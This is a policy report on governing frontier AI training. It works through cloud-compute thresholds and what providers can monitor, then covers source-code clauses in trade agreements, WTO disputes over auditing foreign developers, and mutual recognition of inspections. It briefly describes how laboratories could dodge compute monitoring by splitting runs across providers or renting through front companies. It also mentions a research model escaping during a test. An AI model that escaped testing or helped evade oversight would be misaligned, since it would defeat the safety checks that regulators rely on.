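| Status, December 2026 | Apparently never completed | Passed by the House only | In force |

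The 2026 rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It would not cover a deal like ByteDance's with Oracle if the chips were in the United States.

### How large is a run of 10^26 operations?

To attach safety duties to large training runs, a government would have to decide which rentals are large enough. The size of a run is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

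Suppose a foreign laboratory rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. American export law rates the H100 at 15,832 on a scale that multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For 16-bit numbers, a common choice in training, that makes about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this speed. The total is

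30,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

The run just passes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. At 35 percent utilisation it would reach only 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers the peak speed doubles, and the total could be about 2 × 10^26. The provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it may not know the run's number format or utilisation. A workable rule would therefore set the threshold in chip-days, with standard assumptions about speed and utilisation.

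BIS's limit of 758 H100s is far lower. At the rate above, those chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

### A safety condition in practice

Before renting out the 30,000 chips, the cloud company would check the laboratory's identity and owners, much as in the 2024 proposal. Because the booking is over the threshold, the laboratory would also have to send a government agency a risk assessment and a safety plan, as it might under a conditional chip licence. The agency would give the laboratory a permit number, and the cloud company would refuse to start without one. This keeps a company that wants the sale from judging the safety plan. The rental is worth $144 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip.

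During the run, the cloud company would compare the number of chips in use with the number booked and report any large excess. The laboratory would send test results and incident reports to the agency at agreed stages. If they did not arrive, the agency could order the company to pause the service.

Suspending a laboratory's access would be most effective early in training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a laboratory suspended on day 60 could take its latest copy to another provider and continue there. The agency could require the saved copies to stay on the provider's machines until training is over, but the provider would then have to restrict what the customer can send out. Once the laboratory has finished training and downloaded its model, suspension can only affect its next project.

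It is unclear which law would authorise such a condition. The 2024 proposal relied on emergency powers and dealt with cyberattacks. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over remote access, but its stated purpose is to restrict foreign adversaries. Requiring a British laboratory to test its models would not fit that purpose well, so Congress might have to authorise it separately.

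### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

In the kind of rental that the 2024 proposal covered, the provider runs the hardware and the customer chooses the software. The provider can therefore see, without opening the customer's files, which chips the customer uses and for how long, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training a model. The software Ansari describes can usually recognise this pattern if the customer isn't hiding it.

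None of this shows what the model is learning or whether anyone has tested it. The provider can also miss dangerous work altogether in three situations.

A laboratory could split a training run by training for 50 days with one provider, then moving the half-trained model to another for 50 more. Each provider would see about 5 × 10^25 operations. Using both at once would be harder, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. The 2026 rule adds up capacity across data centres that work together as one, but separate companies would have to report to a common register before anyone could add up their figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of computing power. Such a registry would also need to identify customers reliably, since a laboratory could rent through several front companies.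 The 25 percent ownership test alone would miss a company with five equal owners, because each would hold only 20 percent.

A laboratory can also download a capable open-weight model and train it further for hacking, which may use only a tiny fraction of the 10^26-operation threshold. The provider would see an ordinary job. A lower threshold would catch more of these jobs, but also many harmless ones.

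The 2024 proposal defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, so using a finished model would not have triggered a training report, even if a customer ran thousands of copies of a hacking agent. The 2026 rule avoids this gap for the companies it covers by counting the computing power they can use, whatever they do with it. Its one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content.

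Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing power. They prefer a computing threshold to dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger because it can apply before a model exists, and because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

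### Privacy, cost and lost customers

The 2024 proposal would have affected the privacy of far more people than a safety condition needs to. It would have required basic information from every new customer, Americans included, so that providers could tell who was foreign. Such broad collection made some sense against hackers, who may need only one small server. Very few customers rent 30,000 chips, so a safety condition could exempt everyone else.

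Some companies that commented on an earlier outline in 2021 worried about conflict with European privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law either did not protect the information the bureau wanted or allowed exceptions, but a European court might disagree. Large customers may care more about secrecy than privacy, because the American government would learn from a report that a foreign laboratory had started a major project. The bureau could limit who sees the reports, but a foreign government may not trust it to keep them from American intelligence services.

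Commenters also expected high costs. BIS estimated that a provider would spend $9,440 on setting up its identity checks and $39 on each new foreign account. For the whole industry, it put the yearly cost of checking accounts between $78,000 and $72 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many resellers the rule would affect. It assumed that each firm would open no more than 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, which seems low for a large cloud company. Even so, an identity check would be a trivial expense in a rental worth $144 million. The 2026 rule probably costs more to follow, since chip suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers.

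The objection about lost business is stronger. Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers headquartered outside the United States. BIS promised to consider the competitive harm before barring anyone, but customers might leave over the threat alone. Demand for chips seems to shift when rules change. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the American export controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. However, a billing address doesn't show where the chips went.

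The United States can attach the condition to chips as well as to American cloud companies, so that a laboratory that left Amazon for a French provider would still face it if that provider used Nvidia chips. Nvidia itself now reportedly refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. BIS has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its 2026 rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

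As with export conditions, the main way to avoid these rules would be to use Chinese chips, which are slower and use more power. A European laboratory would probably find it cheaper to write the safety plan than to switch chips.

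## Trade-agreement and WTO limits on auditing foreign AI

A government that wants to audit foreign AI developers may have already promised other countries not to demand some of the information its auditors need. Many recent trade agreements restrict government demands for source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, which cover most of the world's trade, set broader limits on how a country may treat foreign goods and services.

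A developer normally can't sue under these treaties, but its home government can. If the government wins, it may eventually gain the right to retaliate, for example with higher tariffs.

### What the source-code clauses forbid

Negotiators wrote source-code clauses to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company reveal commercial secrets as a condition of selling or investing there. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) dates the first binding clauses to 2018 and argues that they also restrict regulators with better motives. It reproduces the clauses in the Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK, and in the US–Mexico–Canada agreement (USMCA). Two newer clauses appear in India's agreements with the UK (India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*) and the EU (India's Ministry of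 Commerce and Industry, *Chapter 9 Digital Trade*, 2026).

| Agreement | What it protects | Which demands it bans | Who may still see the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | Access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Nobody, under the clause itself |
| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A regulator or court, for a "specific" investigation or inspection |
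| India–UK | Source code and algorithms embedded in it | Any demand for access | Regulators, courts and designated assessment bodies, for an investigation or inspection |
| India–EU | Source code | Access as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Regulators, courts and assessment bodies, even as a condition of sale |

The CPTPP is the strictest of the four agreements. A government may order a developer to change its code to comply with the law, but the treaty's source-code clause gives officials no right to read the code. A regulator who needed to read it would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, such as the one for human life and health.

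The USMCA lets a regulator see code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Critics say this leaves no room for oversight before a product is on sale. A law requiring every developer to file its code before release would be hard to justify under that wording, but an annual inspection of one named developer might count as a specific inspection.

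The India–UK agreement has been in force since 15 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *India-UK trade deal effective today* (2026). Its ban covers any demand for code, whether or not a sale depends on it, but the exception is also broad. The exception leaves out the word "specific", and a footnote confirms that it covers demands meant to promote "algorithmic accountability", so routine inspections seem to be allowed. Officials who see the code must limit access to the people who need it for the task.

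The India–EU agreement is not yet in force, and its published wording could still change in legal revision. Business Standard's *India-EU trade deal may come into force by mid-2027, says EU Ambassador* reports that in November the EU's ambassador expected the two sides to sign it in December and apply it from mid-2027.

In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) argues that the India–EU exceptions are reactive, letting India examine code only after an investigation has begun. The agreement's text seems to allow more. It preserves regulators' right to require code "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use" for an inspection that enforces a law with a legitimate aim, and it lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those aims. A condition of sale applies before the product is sold, so access can't depend on an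 earlier accident.

Kushe also points out that the India–EU text, unlike the India–UK one, does not mention requiring developers to preserve their code. This omission matters less than it seems, because the clause bans requiring developers to transfer code or give access to it, and a law that only required them to keep old versions would do neither.

Each source-code clause protects only software owned by people or companies from the other countries in the agreement. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China, so these clauses don't limit what the AI Office may ask of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

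### The Irion documents and the AI Act

The European Commission restricted public authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code under the AI Act because of a digital trade agreement, according to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, a 2023 Euractiv report. The report describes internal Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. They show that the Commission's trade department sent its digital department several requests about the draft Act.

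*AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) repeats this finding but doesn't confirm it independently, because its source is the Euractiv report and Irion is one of its co-authors.

In June 2022, Irion asked the trade department for its legal assessments of source-code clauses, but the request, titled *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, succeeded only in part. A non-governmental organisation later asked for the department's papers on the AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission found 14 documents but withheld two entirely and parts of two more because it feared that publication would weaken its position in trade talks. It released more in September 2024, after the Act had become law. The Ombudsman did not say whether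 the withheld passages dealt with source code.

The final Act lets national authorities see the source code of a high-risk AI system only if they give reasons, need the code to check compliance, and have found tests and documents insufficient. Trade law may not fully explain these limits, since legislators could also have adopted them to protect trade secrets.

The Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access to a model's source code when evaluating the model. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

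If the AI Office demanded code from a British developer, the UK could object under Article 207 of its trade agreement with the EU, but that article lets regulators require code under laws on "public safety with regard to users online". This exception might cover a chatbot that helps users build weapons. A research model that escapes during a test has no users online, so the EU would probably need one of the agreement's general exceptions.

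### Do the exceptions leave enough room?

Supporters of source-code clauses can argue that the newer exceptions give regulators what they need. Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses, but even they call the drafting of the UK's 2023 agreement with Ukraine significant progress. That agreement's wording is close to the India–UK agreement's and allows checks before release as well as after harm. Regulators can also do much of their work with documents and tests, without reading code.

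Critics worry most about auditors who don't work for a government. The India–UK exception covers a "designated conformity assessment body" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a private auditing firm qualifies. The USMCA exception covers only regulators and courts. Illinois will apply its audit rule from 2028, and a private auditor of a Canadian developer might need the developer's source code to comply. Canada could then argue that the rule breaches the USMCA, if the agreement binds American states on this point.

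Jones and colleagues suggest replacing lists of permitted bodies with a description of the task, so that an exception would cover any assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator. This would solve most of the problem with private auditors, but it would not help consumer groups or trade unions that want to examine a system themselves.

The general exceptions are a less certain defence because a country that relies on one has to prove that it applies. Irion warns that the lack of agreed international standards for AI makes this harder. EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, argues that the clauses could shield harmful practices.

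The clauses may also do little for the companies they are supposed to protect. Jones and colleagues note that the governments accused of forcing disclosure have not signed treaties with source-code clauses. The signatories include Britain and Japan, whose regulators were not known for stealing code. The clauses would be more useful if they bound China, which has opposed them at the WTO.

The exceptions in both Indian agreements look sufficient to let government officials inspect frontier developers, but those in the CPTPP do not. CPTPP members would be wise to renegotiate the clause before they need to carry out such inspections.

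The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for them, and for related rules on data flows and server location, to gain more freedom to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The withdrawal did not cancel its commitments in the USMCA or a 2019 agreement with Japan. New Zealand also stopped negotiating such clauses, after a tribunal found that the CPTPP's version did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. The UK, the EU, Australia, Singapore and Japan have continued to include source-code clauses in their trade agreements.

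The American decision affected talks on e-commerce among WTO members. According to Irion, 86 members were taking part in 2022, and the United States, the EU and Japan all supported a ban on demands for source code. The text negotiators published in July 2024 left out source code. A country that has signed no trade agreement with a source-code clause therefore has no specific WTO duty not to demand source code.

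### Four things an auditor might ask for

Documents are the safest thing for a regulator to request, because risk assessments, test results, incident reports and written accounts of how a developer trained its model are not source code. A footnote in the India–UK agreement explicitly excludes algorithms described in prose from protection. Kushe fears that EU firms could claim such protection under the India–EU text, which lacks this footnote, but a clause about source code is a weak basis for withholding a written report.

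**Testing through an API** should be nearly as safe, because a tester who sends a question to a model and reads the answer doesn't see the interface's source code. Irion disagrees. She points out that programmers write APIs in source code too, and concludes that the clauses could shield APIs from government demands. Her argument would be stronger if a regulator demanded the interface's own code or required developers to adopt a standard interface. Jones and colleagues recommend that future agreements expressly exclude APIs, which would settle the question.

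**Access to weights** is a harder case because none of the four agreements mentions them. Weights are probably outside all four source-code clauses, since they come out of training and nobody writes them as instructions. But experts have no settled definition of source code, and Jones and colleagues note that people often use "code" for machine-learning models because a computer executes them. The USMCA and the India–UK agreement also protect algorithms, but only those expressed or embedded in source code, and weights are stored in a separate file.

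If the clauses do not cover model weights, they protect a developer's ordinary programs better than the weights, which are what a thief would most want. A regulator could lawfully ask for a copy of the weights, but testing the model on the developer's own machines would be safer and would give the developer's government less reason to complain.

The clauses were most obviously written to prevent **access to training code**, but three of them may not apply to it. The CPTPP, the USMCA and the India–EU text prohibit making access to a program's code a condition of selling or using that program or a product that contains it. A developer sells the finished model but keeps the training program in-house, so the model arguably does not contain the training program. The developer could answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the clause, and a panel might agree.

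The India–UK agreement doesn't have this gap because its ban applies even without a sale. An Indian regulator that wanted a British developer's training code would have to use the exception for inspections and keep the code secret afterwards.

### An invented complaint at the WTO

Suppose country C passes a law requiring anyone who offers a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have a certificate from C's safety agency. The agency reads the developer's documents, tests the model and visits the laboratory to check its security and internal use of models. C's two developers get their certificates within three months, while foreign developers wait nine. A model from C's national research institute is exempt.

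A company in country A submits its documents and lets the agency test its model, but refuses the visit. Country C orders network operators and app stores to block the service. Country A complains to the WTO, which sets up a panel to hear the case.

The WTO rules that apply to an AI system depend on whether it is a good or a service. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A robot with a model installed is a good. A subscription to a chatbot that runs on servers in A is most likely a service that A supplies across the border. The status of a model that customers download and keep is uncertain, because WTO members have argued since the late 1990s about whether digital downloads are goods or services.

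The company in this case sells subscriptions, so the panel would mainly apply the GATS.

Under the GATS, a country owes market access and national treatment only in the sectors it has listed. A country that listed "computer and related services" without limits in 1994 might argue that nobody had chatbots in mind. The United States made a similar argument in *US–Gambling*, a case Antigua and Barbuda brought in 2003 against American laws that kept its online casinos out of the American market. The United States had listed "other recreational services" and said it never meant to include gambling. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, ruled in 2005 that the words covered gambling anyway.

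If C had listed nothing relevant, A would have a much weaker case, though C would still have to treat developers from A no worse than those from other foreign countries.

**Market access.** The GATS bans certain limits in listed sectors, including quotas on the number of suppliers. In *US–Gambling* the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. A would argue that C's law has the same effect on A's company, but C admits any number of developers that pass the audit, and a quality requirement is not normally a quota. A's argument would be stronger if the agency issued only five certificates a year.

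**National treatment.** C must not treat foreign services and suppliers less favourably than similar ones of its own. Identical rules can break this duty if they give local firms a competitive advantage. The GATS doesn't require C to compensate for disadvantages that come from being foreign, such as the time inspectors need to travel to A. Travel might explain a few weeks of the extra six months. C would probably lose on the delay if the agency dealt with local applications first, and on the exemption for its research institute if the institute's model competes with the company's.

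If an AI model counted as a good, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) might apply. It covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics and related production methods. A rule that a model must refuse to help with cyberattacks concerns the product's characteristics. A rule about who may enter the laboratory is harder to classify, since it doesn't affect how the model answers. The WTO's Appellate Body faced a similar problem in 2014, in a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, but did not settle which production methods count as related to a product.

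Under the TBT agreement, C's rule must not discriminate, and it must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. C should base the rule on international standards where they would achieve that aim. A might point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. C could reply that a company can have good management procedures and still train a model that helps people hack hospitals.

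### Would the exceptions save the law?

Since C's law treats some local developers better, C would have to justify it under the exceptions in the GATS. One covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. Another covers public order, but only against a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. C could use the first for models that help people make biological weapons, and perhaps the second for models that help them attack banks or power grids.

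To decide whether the law is necessary, the panel would weigh how important C's aim is, how much the audits contribute to it and how much trade they prevent. It would then compare the audits with less restrictive alternatives that A proposes. An alternative counts only if C could reasonably use it to achieve its chosen level of protection.

A might first propose that C rely on the company's documents. C could answer that in 2026 the Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press because developers had not reported them. A might then propose testing through an API. That would be enough for many models, and C would struggle to defend a visit to every laboratory. But officials can't check a laboratory's security or its internal use of models through an API, so C could defend visits to the developers of the most capable models.

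Finally, A might argue that C should have negotiated first. A panel accepted that argument in *US–Gambling*, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel because negotiations have an uncertain outcome and so are not a real alternative to a law. The Appellate Body found the American laws necessary to protect public morals and public order.

The United States nevertheless lost part of the case because a country must apply even a necessary measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. American law appeared to let some domestic companies take remote bets on horse races while keeping foreign ones out, and the United States could not show otherwise. C's exemption for its research institute has the same defect, because being trained by a public institute in C doesn't make an unaudited model safe if it would otherwise be too dangerous to sell.

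A would also object that C is regulating how a company behaves in A. *US–Shrimp* (1998) is the best guide to this argument. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles with devices like those on American boats. The Appellate Body accepted that such a measure could qualify for an exception for conserving natural resources. It declined to rule on whether the exceptions have a territorial limit, because the turtles migrated through American waters, which was a sufficient connection to the United States.

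C needs a similar connection. It can argue that a stolen model could be used against its hospitals, and that AI agents tested abroad can enter its networks. An audit of how the company treats its staff in A would have no such link to C.

The United States initially lost *US–Shrimp* because of how it applied its ban. It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and it refused shrimp caught with the right devices if they came from an uncertified country. It negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained, and gave some much longer than others to adapt. The United States then revised its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a real effort to negotiate, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules in 2001.

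C might prefer the security exception, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The exception applies only in certain situations, the most relevant being war or another emergency in international relations, although its wording seems to let C decide for itself. A panel in 2019 held that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and panels in 2022 rejected American claims that the exception covered steel and aluminium tariffs. An attack by a hostile state using a stolen model might qualify as an emergency, but the general danger that somebody might misuse AI probably would not.

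C would therefore probably lose on the exemption and the waiting times, but it would have a reasonable chance of keeping the audit itself, including visits to the laboratories with the most capable models.

### A law that could survive

C could keep its audits and still remove the worst weaknesses. It would end the exemption for its research institute and put local and foreign applicants in one queue with a published deadline. It would reserve laboratory visits for models above a high risk threshold and let other developers qualify through documents and tests. The law would state which harm in C each part of the audit is meant to prevent.

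Following *US–Shrimp*, C would accept other evidence that gives the same protection, such as a report from a competent auditor in A. It would also offer talks to every government whose developers are affected and give all developers the same time to prepare. The agency would explain any refusal and let the developer challenge it in court.

C would also write its demands with source-code clauses in mind. Inspectors would ask for code only when documents and tests left a question open, and would read it on the developer's premises. This resembles the limit on code access in the AI Act. It slows some audits, but a regulator that has tried documents and tests first can more easily prove that it needed the code.

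None of this would help if A's own government forbade the company to admit inspectors. C could then keep the model out and would have a fairly good defence at the WTO, but WTO law would not give C the right to enter the laboratory.

### What a ruling is worth

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody can decide it, so the panel's report never becomes binding. Either A or C could use such an appeal to block a ruling against it.

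Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. They include the EU, China, Japan and the UK, but not the United States. A Chinese complaint about an EU ban on DeepSeek could therefore end in a binding decision, while an American complaint about a ban on OpenAI could stall. A 2021 EU regulation lets the EU retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing it.

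Even a binding ruling has limited force. The losing country must bring its law into line in future, but it does not have to compensate the blocked company for lost sales. If the country refuses to change its law, the winner may retaliate up to an amount that arbitrators set. After *US–Gambling*, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, and the United States did not open its market to Antigua's casinos.

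A complaint about source code would go to a panel under a trade agreement outside the WTO, because the duty comes from that agreement. These panels' rulings usually can't be appealed, so the losing government can't use an appeal to block them. A CPTPP member that demanded a Japanese developer's code could therefore face a final ruling sooner than a WTO member that barred the same developer from its market.

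## Accepting another country's rules or inspections as good enough

A country that can't get its own inspectors or testers to a foreign developer may be able to rely on another government's work. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested one of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, so an agreement to accept British results might have spared the EU part of its long wait for access.

Governments already make such arrangements for medicines, personal data and share trading. How much control a country gives up depends on what it accepts.

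| What the country accepts | What it still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The requirements that the product must meet | Article 39 of the EU AI Act |
| Inspections | What to do about the inspectors' findings | US–EU agreement on drug plants |
| A whole body of law | Whether that law is still good enough | EU decisions on data protection abroad |

Countries usually accept each other's tests and inspections through mutual recognition agreements, which bind both sides. A country usually accepts a whole body of foreign law through an equivalence decision, which finds that the foreign rules achieve the same result as its own. It makes this decision alone and can withdraw it.

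### How the US and EU came to share drug inspections

The United States and the EU first agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's drug-plant inspections, but they never fully implemented that part of the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

The second attempt began with several years of checks. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), an FDA official's account, describes how American experts went to Europe from 2014 to watch EU officials audit the drug inspectorates of all 28 member states. The FDA wanted to know whether each country's inspectors worked to a standard similar to its own and whether their conflict-of-interest rules were as protective. It also needed a confidentiality commitment from each regulator, because inspection reports contain companies' secrets.

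The revised agreement of 2017, as published on EUR-Lex, uses the term "equivalence assessment" for the EU's check and "capability assessment" for the United States' check. The American term suggests a narrower question, whether a foreign authority can do the job, which may be easier to answer than whether two legal systems match.

The agreement between the EU and the US to recognise each other's pharmaceutical inspections began operating on 1 November 2017. The EU had already accepted the FDA, and the FDA had accepted eight European authorities, including those of France, Italy and the UK, as Pharmacy Times' *FDA takes step toward additional global pharmaceutical manufacturing inspections* reported. The FDA accepted the others in small groups, ending with Slovakia on 11 July 2019. It took five years to assess them all, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical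 inspections finalised*.

RAPS noted that importers had to keep testing each batch of medicine until the FDA had recognised every member state. One slow assessment could therefore delay savings for everyone. Since July 2019, importers of American-made medicines for people have been able to rely on tests done in the United States.

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in Europe after reading reports from European inspectors. European authorities had also made 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had made 14 at theirs. The 157 come to about 75 a year, which is modest next to the 977 foreign inspections the FDA made in 2019, though most European countries had joined the agreement only partway through the period. Abdoo also cites a committee of the US National Academies that found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work anywhere.

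The agreement has grown slowly. It has covered veterinary medicines since 2023, but the FDA did not finish assessing the European authorities for these products until May 2026. The two sides had planned to consider including human vaccines by July 2022, but the agreement still did not cover them in June 2026.

An extension of the US-EU inspection agreement that took effect in October 2025 is a more useful model for AI. European regulators may now rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, so a single American visit to a factory in India can serve both markets. The FDA has similar agreements with Switzerland and the UK, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The United States and the EU both keep the right to inspect plants in each other's territory at any time, so neither has to rely completely on the other's inspections.

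AI regulators would have far fewer foreign authorities to assess. But they would first need inspections to recognise, and none of the laws discussed so far routinely sends government inspectors into AI laboratories. Their assessments would also go out of date faster, because an institute that can test today's chatbots well may lack the skills to test the agents of two years from now.

### Data protection and the courts

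EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. If the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough, known as an adequacy decision, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. Mondaq's Swedish legal commentary *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* explains that the Commission must keep reviewing the decision and can withdraw it.

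The Commission has adopted three such decisions for the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Lawyers call the judgments *Schrems I* and *Schrems II*, after Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy activist behind the cases. Each time, thousands of companies lost the legal basis for their data transfers and had to find another.

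The United States changed its rules to win a third decision. An executive order limited intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and provided for a special court to hear complaints. The Commission then approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in 2023. A later president could revoke the order, but the prospect of recognition can lead a country to improve its rules.

Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision, and the court dismissed his case in September 2025. It held that a foreign country's protection does not have to be identical to the EU's, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. But the court considered American protection as it stood in 2023, so its ruling does not establish that the protection is still adequate.

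Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States among the parties. The appeal might not settle the main question, because Latombe sued directly instead of going through a national court. He therefore also has to show that the decision directly affects him (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

A new problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC polices American companies that join the framework. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) warns that the FTC's loss of independence may undermine the adequacy decision, which relied partly on independent bodies. Noyb, Schrems's organisation, has asked the European Commission to withdraw the decision and plans to challenge it in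 court. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both governments, who run the framework and so have an interest in defending it, said in November that the ruling does not endanger it.

A court could likewise annul an equivalence decision on AI safety. A foreign developer that had relied on its home country's rules would suddenly have to meet the EU's, so the decision should give developers time to adapt after an annulment.

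A weak decision on AI could also stay in force longer than a weak one on data. Schrems could complain about the transfer of his own data, but before an accident, it is hard for any one person to show that a badly tested foreign model has affected them, so there may be nobody with standing to sue.

### The Swiss stock exchanges

A recognised country can lose its status even if its rules are as good as before. Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade many shares on EU markets or on foreign exchanges that the Commission considers equivalent. The Commission recognised American, Hong Kong and Australian exchanges without a time limit, but the Swiss ones for only a year. It tied renewal to progress on a broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU.

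The Commission extended recognition by six months, then let it lapse at the end of June 2019 because Switzerland had not approved the treaty. The Commission had not found that Swiss supervision of exchanges had become inadequate.

Switzerland retaliated by barring EU markets from trading Swiss companies' shares. This freed EU firms from the duty to trade those shares inside the EU, so they could keep buying them in Zurich. Trading moved to the Swiss exchange, and in 2021 Switzerland ended the treaty talks anyway. The UK, which had left the EU by then, recognised the Swiss exchanges that year.

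Governments would be at least as tempted to bargain with recognition of AI rules. A government could withdraw recognition during a dispute over tariffs or chips, which would hurt developers for reasons unrelated to safety. It could also recognize a country with weak rules in return for a trade concession. That would be worse for safety and would attract fewer complaints, because the developers concerned would benefit.

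Fixed criteria and published reasons would make both kinds of bargain harder to hide. The drug agreement is better protected because each side benefits from the other's inspections and would lose that benefit if it withdrew.

### What the AI Act and SB 53 allow

The AI Act allows recognition of foreign testing bodies, but not for the models most relevant here. *Article 39* says that a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body, an organisation that checks certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

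With such an agreement, a British company could check a high-risk product in London and clear it for sale in Germany. It would check the product against the AI Act, so the EU would be accepting British testing but not British law.

Article 39 belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The separate chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require a certificate from a notified body, so foreign testers have no certificate to issue. The Act also doesn't exempt foreign developers that follow similar rules at home.

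A developer could still send the AI Office a report from a foreign institute as evidence that it had tested its model properly. The Office could decide how much weight to give the report, and could still demand its own evaluation.

California's SB 53 includes a limited form of equivalence. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If a developer tells the Office that it intends to follow the designated federal standard, California treats the developer as meeting the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard.

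If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California's law. A large developer could then owe California up to $1 million for ignoring federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

This option covers only incident reports, so the developer must still publish its safety framework and transparency reports under California law. It also accepts only federal standards, so a developer could not use its reports to the EU instead. California could end up with less information, because a federal standard can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report anything to the state.

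### Joint testing

National AI institutes have begun testing models together, which is a first step towards accepting each other's results. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger exercise on AI agents followed in July 2025. Participants used both exercises mainly to examine how to test, not to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell.

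In February 2026 the institutes' international network published the practices its members agree on for automated evaluations. But the network has not produced an arrangement that lets a developer that passes a test in one country skip it in another.

Countries need shared evaluation methods before they can accept each other's results. Institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or set it different tasks, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points out. The report, published in November by the Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, recommends that countries begin with joint evaluations and "gradually explore" mutual recognition of results.

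The same report compares 24 countries, including the United States, China, the UK and the largest EU members. At the end of August 2026, fewer than 30 percent of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement".

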